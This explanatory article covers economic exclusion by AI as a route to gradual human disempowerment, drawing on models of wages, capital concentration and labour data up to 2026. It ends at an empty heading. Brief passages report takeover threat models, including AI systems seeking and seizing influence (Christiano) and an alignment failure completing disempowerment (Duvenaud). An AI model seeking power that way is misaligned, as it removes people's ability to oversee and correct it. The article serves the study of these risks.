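# Economic exclusion by AI as a route to human disempowerment

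## What would it mean for AI to shut people out of the economy?

Economic exclusion by AI is a hypothetical process in which people lose the ability to obtain food, housing, energy and other resources because they have too little income, property, credit or public support. This happens without anyone attacking them, as AI systems take over the work people used to be paid for, firms and governments reorganise around those systems, and less and less money reaches ordinary households. Researchers usually treat this as the economic part of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually takes over their roles in each. For some years, the discussion stayed within a small circle of AI researchers. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* took it to a general audience in October 2026.

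### Four ways to get money

In a market economy, sellers set prices, and goods such as food and housing go to buyers who can pay. Need alone doesn't entitle anyone to goods, so a supermarket has no commercial reason to stock food for a hungry person with no money. This system works tolerably well in rich countries because most people there have income from one or more of four channels.

Wages are the largest channel for most working-age households. Property pays interest, dividends, rent or a private pension, and its owner can also sell it. Credit lets people spend income they expect to have later. Public support includes cash benefits, state pensions and tax-funded services such as schooling. Gifts and charity mostly pass on money that somebody else received through one of these four channels.

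Suppose a couple with one child rent their home and spend $4,500 a month. Their two jobs bring in $4,200 after tax, a child benefit adds $240, and interest on $24,000 of savings adds $60. Both lose their jobs to software and cannot find others. Unemployment insurance pays them $1,500 a month for six months, so they draw $2,700 a month from savings. They have about $7,800 left when the insurance stops, and that runs out in the eighth month. A credit card with a $10,000 limit covers a little over two more months, unless the bank cuts the limit when it sees that their salaries have stopped. Before the year ends, they have only the $240 monthly child benefit, and their rent and power bills have not fallen.

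In an ordinary recession, one of the two would usually find work sooner. The example also shows how much the other channels depend on wages. Lenders look at pay slips, most people's savings began as pay, and taxes on work fund a good deal of public support. A family living on a large share portfolio would not have these problems, and an AI boom might well make it richer. In an interview recorded in August 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, University of Toronto computer scientist David Duvenaud said that people today can be fairly relaxed about losing everything because they can sell their labour and start again. Once nobody buys labour, a person's only asset is whatever capital they hold, and it is hard to see how anyone who loses it recovers.

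### The argument of Kulveit and co-authors

The main statement of the wider idea dates from January 2025 and comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*; Duvenaud is one of the six authors. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe turned on a sudden event, such as an AI system outwitting its overseers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that steady improvement in AI, with no coordinated grab for power by the systems themselves, already carries a substantial risk that people end up without influence. Their case rests on six claims, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* restates in plain terms:

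1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests, roughly and on the whole. Wars and pollution are exceptions to a record of longer lives and growing wealth.
2. Several things keep them that way, among them elections, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. A system that relies less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
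4. AI may beat people to key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which pulls the system further from what people want.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people, for instance, can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion.
6. People could therefore lose influence bit by bit, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

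The second claim combines two kinds of protection. A shorter conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), distinguishes explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from an implicit alignment that arises because societal systems cannot function without human participation. A shopper who stops buying a product exercises explicit control. Implicit alignment protects people without their having to decide anything. For example, a hospital that needs nurses has to pay them enough to live on, whatever its managers think of them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, adding that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

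In the economy, both protections depend on paid work. Consumer choice takes money, and most people get their money by doing something that somebody needs. Mass job loss would therefore remove the implicit protection of being needed immediately, and the explicit protection of consumer choice a little later, as savings ran down. People would still have the vote, at least formally, but much would depend on whether governments kept answering to voters whose work they no longer needed.

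The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues accept that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare. They attribute this to growth having always required people, so that anyone who wanted growth had to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. But because every economy in history has needed people, the record also fits a rival explanation, in which laws, elections and ordinary decency account for much of the improvement. Rich countries today support millions of pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, which is some evidence for the rival explanation. A defender of the argument can answer that workers' taxes pay for that support and that most voters expect to grow old. Neither side can point to a society in which nearly everyone was economically unnecessary. Oil states come closest, but they are a poor match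 because they still need their people for many things.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would keep people from stopping even if they saw this coming, because those who keep people involved fall behind those who don't. Duvenaud grants that good advice from AI systems could help people coordinate, and calls this the biggest reason for hope.

### Two figures, checked

Kulveit and colleagues cite two figures for the United States to show how central people still are to the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, which indicates how much of the economy's output serves consumers. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, is about 60%, which indicates how much of that output people can claim because their work is useful.

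YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which draws on official data, supports the spending figure. It puts the share at 68.2% of GDP in September 2025, against a long-term average of 64.4%. Spending has since grown to an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That is about 6% more than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation. There is no visible shift in production away from consumers. But a national total does not show who is buying, and a small wealthy group could keep it high while many other households cut back.

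The labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, was 52.7% in the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). That is the lowest level since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Measured instead as a share of gross domestic income, pay and benefits were 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

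So 60% is a fair description of the later twentieth century but too high for 2026. Some of the gap may come from differing definitions, since statisticians disagree over what to divide by and how to treat the self-employed. But the labour share has clearly fallen, which is hard to reconcile with describing it as stable. This does not show that AI caused the fall. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before software could do much office work. With consumption high and the labour share low, the two series also suggest that, of the four channels, American households probably rely more on property, public money and borrowing to pay for their spending than they used to.

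### Poorer, or only smaller?

Kulveit and colleagues use "disempowerment" for two very different conditions. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before or grow richer, but their share of wealth and economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably obtain even necessities, although the economy as a whole is rich.

Suppose the invented couple kept an income, and it doubled in real terms while the economy grew a hundredfold. They would eat better and live in a larger flat. But their share of total income would fall to a fiftieth of what it was, so few firms would plan around them as customers. Duvenaud expects the early stages to look roughly like this. He told 80,000 Hours that cheaper goods and better services would probably make the short run very good for the average person, while a machine economy might grow to hundreds or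 thousands of times the size of today's economy.

A faint version of the relative pattern appears in ordinary statistics, though it is very far from disempowerment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in American business rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly pay rose 0.7%.

The argument is weakest in the step from relative to absolute disempowerment. Most people would become relatively disempowered if their labour lost its value and they owned little of whatever was growing. Absolute disempowerment requires more, because even a tiny share of an enormous economy would buy plenty of food unless the price of necessities rose faster than the value of that share. This could happen if, for example, machines and people competed for the same land and energy. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small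 income from property forever, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the account. He worries about how exposed they would be as nominal owners of something they neither ran nor understood.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat permanent disempowerment as an endpoint distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and one that humanity could reach while materially comfortable. They consider disempowerment permanent if people could no longer regain their influence, so handing decisions to AI does not count as long as people can replace the system or revise the arrangement.

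### Three ways to lose a flat

Writers sometimes say that AI could "withdraw" resources from people, which can refer to three different events. The couple's flat can serve as an example.

A company that wants the building for other purposes may outbid the couple by offering the landlord twice the rent. More money would solve their problem, but they have nothing to appeal against, because no one has wronged them or made a decision about them.

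An automated system may refuse people who have enough money. Someone may have the rent, for example, but their bank's fraud software freezes their account or the landlord's screening program rejects their application. More money would not help them, but a person with the authority to overrule the software would.

Somebody may also take what people own, by fraud, by force or through a change in the law. Courts and property registers offer some defence against this, but they don't protect people from high prices.

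Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument is mostly about outbidding, which is the least dramatic of these and the one for which existing law offers the least remedy. The categories can overlap, as when rising prices lead to a legal claim on someone's home. Duvenaud's example is property tax, which rises as land becomes more valuable to others, until an owner who produces nothing has to sell.

AI could shut people out of the economy without ruling them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. They also summarise a 2024 paper by Bales that divides disempowerment into domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where AI undermines people's power to acquire desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where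 AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. Economic exclusion is closest to incapacitation.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this idea in the essay "What failure looks like" (2019). Machine learning makes it easier to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or reported satisfaction, than what people actually want. Christiano described a society that pursues such measures more and more forcefully until people can no longer correct its course. The essay also describes a more abrupt failure, in which AI systems seek influence and seize it.

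Andrew Critch's "production web" (2021) is the closest precursor to the economic argument. In Critch's story, companies automate their management as well as their labour, then trade more and more with one another in ways too fast and complicated for people to follow. Each company succeeds by ordinary business standards, but together they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included this kind of harm in their 2023 taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, in a class where responsibility is so diffuse that nobody in particular is to blame. The production web is a story, with no model or data behind it. Kulveit and colleagues added a reason why economies had served people until now, and extended the argument to culture and the state.

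### How likely do its proponents think it is?

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. 80,000 Hours, which lists gradual disempowerment among the world's pressing problems, is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to assign a probability to any of their endpoints. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%.

That figure covers much more than economic exclusion. Duvenaud defines doom as a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are dead. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the word only for extinction, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Duvenaud's number also depends heavily on what counts as a loss. He would put doom at 5% to 10% if a future full of thriving, competing machine descendants counted as good. Most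 of that remaining risk is that a single lasting power locks in the wrong values. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked him to divide the total between sudden and gradual routes, he did not give a split. The future he considers most likely combines the two, with partial gradual disempowerment followed by an alignment failure or a faster takeover that completes it.

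## Would people still be able to earn a living?

Wages are the largest of the four channels. Economists have mostly studied their future through the limiting case of full automation, in which AI and robots can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen, but studying it helps distinguish the share of national income that goes to workers from what a worker can buy with an hour's pay, which are easy to confuse.

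### What one essential task is worth

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe an economy with three inputs. K is physical capital, which covers every machine that does something physical, including computer chips and robots. H is human cognitive work. AI is the software that can direct machines in place of a person. Output, Y, depends on K and on a combined cognitive input, S, to which people and AI both contribute:

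Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponents determine how easily one input can replace another. A negative θ means that extra machines add little without extra instructions, and vice versa. For example, extra lorries are of little use without something to drive them.

The share of income that goes to workers depends on ω. If ω is negative, people and AI each need the other. If it is between 0 and 1, AI can do the cognitive work alone. An invented example shows how much ω matters. It has one unit of human work, a β of one half, and a growing amount of AI, and each input earns what it adds to output.

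| Amount of AI | Cognitive input if ω = −1 | People's share of the pay for it | Cognitive input if ω = 1 | People's share of the pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 5.5 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 500.5 | 0.1% |

When ω is −1, a thousandfold increase in AI only doubles the cognitive input, and nearly all the money goes to people because they are scarce. When ω is 1, the same increase in AI raises the cognitive input five-hundredfold, and people's share of the money falls to almost nothing.

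In a middle case, AI can do some essential tasks alone, but a fraction κ still needs people. All workers move into the tasks that need people. As everything else gets cheaper, these human tasks take up a growing share of total spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and their usual example is the string quartet, which needs four players however productive factories become. Growiec and colleagues find that the labour share eventually settles at the level it would have reached if AI had remained a tool. This holds even if κ is small, provided output cannot keep growing without the human tasks.

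If no essential task needs people, labour's share of income falls to zero. The income then goes to the owners of physical capital, because once software is plentiful, chips and robots become the scarce inputs.

These results describe workers as a group over the very long run. Growiec and colleagues expect people whose tasks are hard to automate to earn much more, and people in fully automatable jobs to earn only what a machine would cost. In all their scenarios, AI's share of income rises at first, so the labour share could fall for years even in an economy that will always need people.

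### Rising wages, then a collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine how pay might change as AI advances toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, only people can do the tasks above it, and the point keeps moving up.

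Automating a task affects pay in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks left to people, but it also pushes the workers who did that task into the remaining ones. The first effect is larger when machines do little, and the second becomes larger as they do more. Investment helps workers because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the build-up of capital. If automation gets too far ahead, people are no longer scarcer than machines, and their pay drops to what a unit of machinery earns. This can happen even while some tasks still need people.

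Korinek and Suh simulated several automation scenarios, each starting with about 66% of income going to workers. If the portion of tasks that needs people shrinks by 1% a year, output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year indefinitely. If full automation arrives within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse shortly before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

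The size of the collapse depends on the model's parameter values. With the values used, the wage starts at about 1.40 units of output and ends at 0.50, a fall of 64%. A worker on $50,000 would end up with about $18,000 and stay there, while the economy grew by 18% a year. If the task ranking has no upper end and the values stay the same, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by about 9%. The model is deliberately simple, with one unit of machinery replacing exactly one unit of labour, so these figures are not forecasts. They show, however, that a period of rising wages would be poor evidence against a later collapse.

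The outlook is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh show that wages then eventually collapse even if some tasks always need people, as long as those tasks keep shrinking as a share of all tasks. In a simulation where 10% of income goes to the owners of the fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years.

### Worth the computing they save

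*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), treats computing power as the scarce resource. It assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power and that the supply grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless this work expands too. Food and energy production are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and crafts, is supplementary. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay human for good because the computing power has better uses.

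Pay then has a ceiling:

W ≤ A × C

C is the computing needed to replicate an hour of someone's work, and A is what a unit of computing adds to output, so an hour's pay can't exceed A times C. If $12 of computing can replace an hour of an accountant's work, no client will pay the accountant $13. Both A and C settle at fixed values while the total amount of computing keeps growing, so workers' share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers together already perform about 10^21, and that the total could one day reach 10^54.

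Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. In an efficient market, such a move can't raise output, so these workers must already be adding, and earning, at least their old wages in the economy with AI.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two models differ in what workers take into the zone. Restrepo's earlier economy runs on human skill alone, while Korinek and Suh's workers start out with machines, and their wage after the collapse equals what they would produce without any. Real bakers need ovens, flour and electricity, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to expand the supply of some of them, including energy. The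 proof also covers only workers' total pay. If AI advances in jumps, an individual worker's pay drops suddenly once software can do the last task left to that person.

### Two loaves an hour

A common reply to these concerns is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least, even if one of them is better at everything. Economics blogger Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. Suppose some computing power could provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the same computing power could instead do $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would be wasteful, so the human doctor would keep the job despite being five times worse at it.

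Smith doesn't think cheaper AI would change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, and diverting it to anything else would mean giving those up. If average income reached $10 million, rich customers would not hesitate to pay $2,000 to see a doctor. An article on Econlib adds that people are limited by time, while AI is limited by computing. As a rough precedent, cities, transport and telecommunications have over the past three centuries put less able workers into competition with tens or hundreds of millions of more able ones, and the less able workers' incomes still rose a great deal.

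Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of software or 50 loaves of bread, while a person can make 1 unit of software or 2 loaves. The AI gives up two units of software for each loaf it bakes, but the person gives up only half a unit, so the person should bake and trade for software. If an AI-hour costs $0.50, software costs half a cent a unit and bread costs one cent a loaf. The person gains from trade, because an hour's baking buys four units of software, and they could have written only one in that time.

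But the AI can also bake a loaf for one cent. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so someone who bakes two loaves an hour earns at most $0.02 an hour. That still buys two loaves, because bread has become cheaper too, but the person will struggle to afford anything that AI has not made cheaper. If rent stays at $1,500 a month, paying it takes 75,000 hours of baking, and a month has about 730 hours. People can therefore fail to earn a living wage even though comparative advantage guarantees that they have something to trade.

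The example depends almost entirely on the price of an AI-hour. At $500, the person could earn at most $20 an hour and would have to work 75 hours to pay the rent. Smith's argument therefore works only if something keeps AI expensive. Smith says this explicitly in the 2026 version, which requires a limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of chips or a legal cap on the land and energy that data centres use. Even then, in Restrepo's model the price of computing stays above zero but levels off, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo also points out that textbook specialisation fails when one trading partner is enormous, because that partner makes both goods and sets their prices, as the AI does with bread.

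Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) makes the pessimistic case with a standard production function, Y = A·L^a·K^b, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital. In this model, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If AI can do any job, adding AI systems amounts to adding workers. With a at 0.6, ten times as many workers using the same machines would cut the wage by 60%. Ten times as many machines could restore the wage, and better technology could raise it above its original level. But nobody can multiply land in the same way, and technology must eventually approach physical limits. In the past, wages had a floor because workers who could not eat died, which made labour scarcer. If AI systems can replace people, the floor becomes the running cost of an AI system, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person.

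The article puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses about wages only, and people might have other income. Comparative advantage is compatible with any wage above zero, and this logical point is more secure than the estimates.

### What could keep wages up

Some customers want a person to do the work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. Restrepo doubts that the preference for people would survive a large difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. The preference is probably more likely to last where the person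 is part of what the customer is buying, as in live music or sport. People still watch human chess players decades after computers overtook them, though few people make a living from chess.

The customers also need money. People who cut one another's hair and teach one another's children can keep each other busy, but they still have to buy food and power from outside their circle, so someone with another source of income has to buy their services.

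Physical jobs may last longer than office jobs, because robots could lag behind software. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* models a version of this. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would. That would hurt many office workers, but it is far from a collapse, even though Anthropic generally expects AI to advance very quickly.

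Limited computing power gives Smith's argument some support for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people on a 40-hour week. The world has several billion workers, so frontier AI could not replace them all unless each agent did several times as much per hour as a person.

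However, the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, and many jobs don't need the best AI. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the cost of a job fell at that pace, an AI that cost $20 an hour would cost about 12 cents an hour two years later. The measurements come from tests of mathematics, science and games, and costs may fall more slowly for ordinary jobs. But the cost of a fixed level of performance is the right measure here, since an employer only needs AI that is good enough for the job.

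### When people aren't worth hiring at any wage

The textbook model of trade leaves out the costs of finding workers, training them, checking their work and correcting their mistakes. In the bread example, the trade stops being worthwhile if these costs come to more than two cents an hour. Duvenaud made this point in the 80,000 Hours interview, comparing future workers to 12-year-olds, whom companies would not want even at a dollar an hour. Duvenaud expects employers to regard people as unreliable, and to think it irresponsible to let a human surgeon operate when a machine is safer. Wiblin added that once firms have rebuilt their offices and factories around AI, a person in the process might slow everything down. That person's contribution would then be negative, so no wage above zero would make them worth hiring.

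These costs could also fall, because AI could supervise people, check their work and handle their payroll much more cheaply than managers do today. Duvenaud's argument is strongest for fast, tightly connected work where one error spreads, and weaker for work such as cleaning windows or looking after a garden.

Competition among AI systems could lower the ceiling on human wages further. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated freelance market in which AI agents bid for work. The agents had no minimum wage and could take several jobs at once. When the platform published earlier winning prices, they kept undercutting one another and spent less time on training. Human freelancers behave similarly in open auctions, but they have to stop at a price they can live on.

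Pessimists often compare workers to horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply once motor vehicles arrived. Noahpinion takes the analogy seriously and attributes the decline to competition for scarce resources. Feed became cheaper, but horses also needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, both of which had become worth more in other uses.

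Critics answer that people can learn new trades and use new tools, whereas an engine replaced nearly everything a working horse could do. This objection fails under full automation, because AI could by definition do the new trades too. Critics add that people, unlike horses, own the machines, spend the profits and vote. That is a good reason to doubt that people would share the fate of horses, but it has little to do with wages. It relies on property and public support, which would have to provide people's income if wages failed.

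### What had happened to workers by late 2026

The American labour share has fallen to a record low of 52.7%, as one would expect if AI were displacing workers. The fall would also fit Growiec and colleagues' mildest scenario, in which people stay essential and AI's share of income rises only temporarily. But other third-quarter figures don't look much like mass displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 2.6% more output than a year earlier from 0.2% more hours of work, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%. Employers used about as much labour as before and kept more of the proceeds. AI may have contributed, but stronger pricing power would produce similar figures, and the labour share began falling before capable AI existed.

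Growiec and colleagues cite some evidence from Minniti and co-authors (2025) that AI development causes the labour share to fall across European regions. Growiec and colleagues still describe AI's economic effects so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

National totals can hide losses among people at the start of their careers, who tend to do the routine work that AI handles best. Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025) reported warnings from two executives, though neither warning was a measurement of job losses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and a LinkedIn executive said it was already taking jobs from new graduates.

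"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a bad year at particular companies cannot explain the gap. But the study measures how exposed an occupation is to AI, not whether an employer used it, and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit young programmers at about the same time.

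Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reached a different result for Denmark in "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025). They linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations, and found average effects close to zero. Both results can be true, since a firm can stop hiring juniors without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies predate the far more capable AI agents of 2026.

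Call centres should be among the first places to show an effect, because the work is largely conversation and employers can easily measure its cost. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show employment lower than a year earlier. The timing and the break with a long trend point to AI, but timing alone cannot rule out weak demand or a shift to other kinds of customer service.

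Trends in call-centre jobs also vary by country. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry's association in the Philippines counts 1.68 million full-time workers, up about 4%. Economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that this may be because software that reduces language barriers makes it easier to hire workers across borders. An early AI translation feature on eBay, for example, raised international exports by 17.5%. AI could thus remove some call-centre jobs while moving others abroad.

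Jamaica's outsourcing industry, by contrast, lost a third of its jobs in two years and now employs about 40,000 people, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, a shortage of skilled workers and Hurricane Melissa. Trade associations in both countries have an interest in telling clients that human agents are still worth hiring, so their accounts of AI's role deserve some caution. Whatever the cause, the losses matter beyond the people who held the jobs because, according to Revelio Labs, call centres had for more than a decade been among the most dependable routes into formal office work in middle- and lower-income countries.

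## Could people live on what they own instead?

Losing wages would do people little harm if they owned the machines that replaced them. People own practically all the world's capital today, directly or through companies, pension funds and governments. Growiec and colleagues found that under full automation, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. If courts kept enforcing property rights and nobody took anything by force, humanity would then live on income from property instead of work, and a fast-growing economy could make people very rich as a group. How well individuals lived would depend on who owned the capital at the start and whether they could keep it.

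### Hammers that need no hands

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, assume that people would still own the capital, but expect ownership to become extremely unequal. They start from a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, which argued that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

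Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers then. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as rich people accumulated capital, each machine earned less and each worker became more valuable. Wages rose, and the inequality corrected itself. They compare this to a desert where a few people own the oases. One owner can get richer by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

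Robots that can work without people would break this mechanism. An extra robot would be useful no matter how many already existed, so owners could keep adding to their income without raising anyone's wages. Small differences in saving would then compound for as long as families maintained them. Someone who spent their capital could never rebuild it, because they would have no wages to save from.

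Money would probably also buy more than it does now. Rich people often struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are rare, hard to identify and sometimes unwilling to sell. Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had far more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved much more. An AI that does engineering can be copied, so anyone who could pay for the computing would get the best one. People with talent but no capital would lose the main advantage that has let outsiders overtake the rich.

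### Who owns what now

The top 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, and the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top share is the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. Business ownership, which would matter most in an automated economy, is even more concentrated. The table uses Federal Reserve figures for the second quarter of 2026 from *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey 2026) and *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov 2026). Most of the averages are based on Osmonbekov's count of 136,779 households in the top 0.1%.

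| Households, by wealth | Net worth | Average | Company shares and funds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $28 trillion | $204 million | $16.2 trillion | $118 million |
| Next 0.9% | $32.5 trillion | $26 million | $16.7 trillion | $14 million |
| Bottom 50% | $4.3 trillion | $63,000 | $0.37 trillion | $5,500 |

These averages overstate what the poorer half owns, since about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In a January 2025 survey for the Philadelphia Fed's *Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market*, 57% of adults said they personally owned no shares. Other national surveys find that around 60% do own shares, probably because they also count what the rest of the household owns. Many of these holdings are small or are in retirement accounts. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19% of families owned shares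 directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000.

The stock market has made American households richer but also more exposed to a crash. Shares made up a record 33% of their wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Some of the recent concentration of wealth may therefore reverse. Eric Zwick, a University of Chicago economist, told Osmonbekov that the gap within the top 1% seemed to come more from particular shocks than from a deep structural change.

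Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income inequality is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

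Trammell and Patel expect a worse outcome than 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in housing. A cheap house isn't used to build or run AI, and part of its value comes from being near other people's jobs. The fastest growth may come from young private companies, which most savers cannot invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. AI could narrow the gap by making it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings, though Trammell and Patel doubt that it would close the gap entirely.

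### Living on very little capital

The couple who lost their jobs to software had $24,000 in savings, which earned $60 a month, or 3% a year. To cover their spending of $4,500 a month at that rate, they would need $1.8 million. An automated economy might pay much higher returns. At 20% a year, after inflation, $270,000 would be enough, and $24,000 would grow to that in a little over 13 years if they spent none of it. But they have to live on those savings, and even with unemployment insurance the money is gone within a year, too soon for the higher returns to help much.

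Young people are in a similar position, since they have usually had little time to save. American families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, while the youngest families became poorer over the past three years, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Today the young catch up by saving part of their pay. Without wages, they would depend mostly on what their parents had and whether their parents passed it on early enough to help.

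Whole countries could get stuck in the same way. Over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop when production no longer needs the workers, leaving each country's income per person roughly proportional to its starting capital. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners often own them.

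Gifts from the rich could provide for people with no capital if the economy grew enough. American billionaires' wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold from its 2024 level before 1% of it could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. That would take around 67 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's simulation, though faster growth could do it within a generation. People with no capital would still depend on someone's generosity or on the state.

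### Why owners might lose their lead

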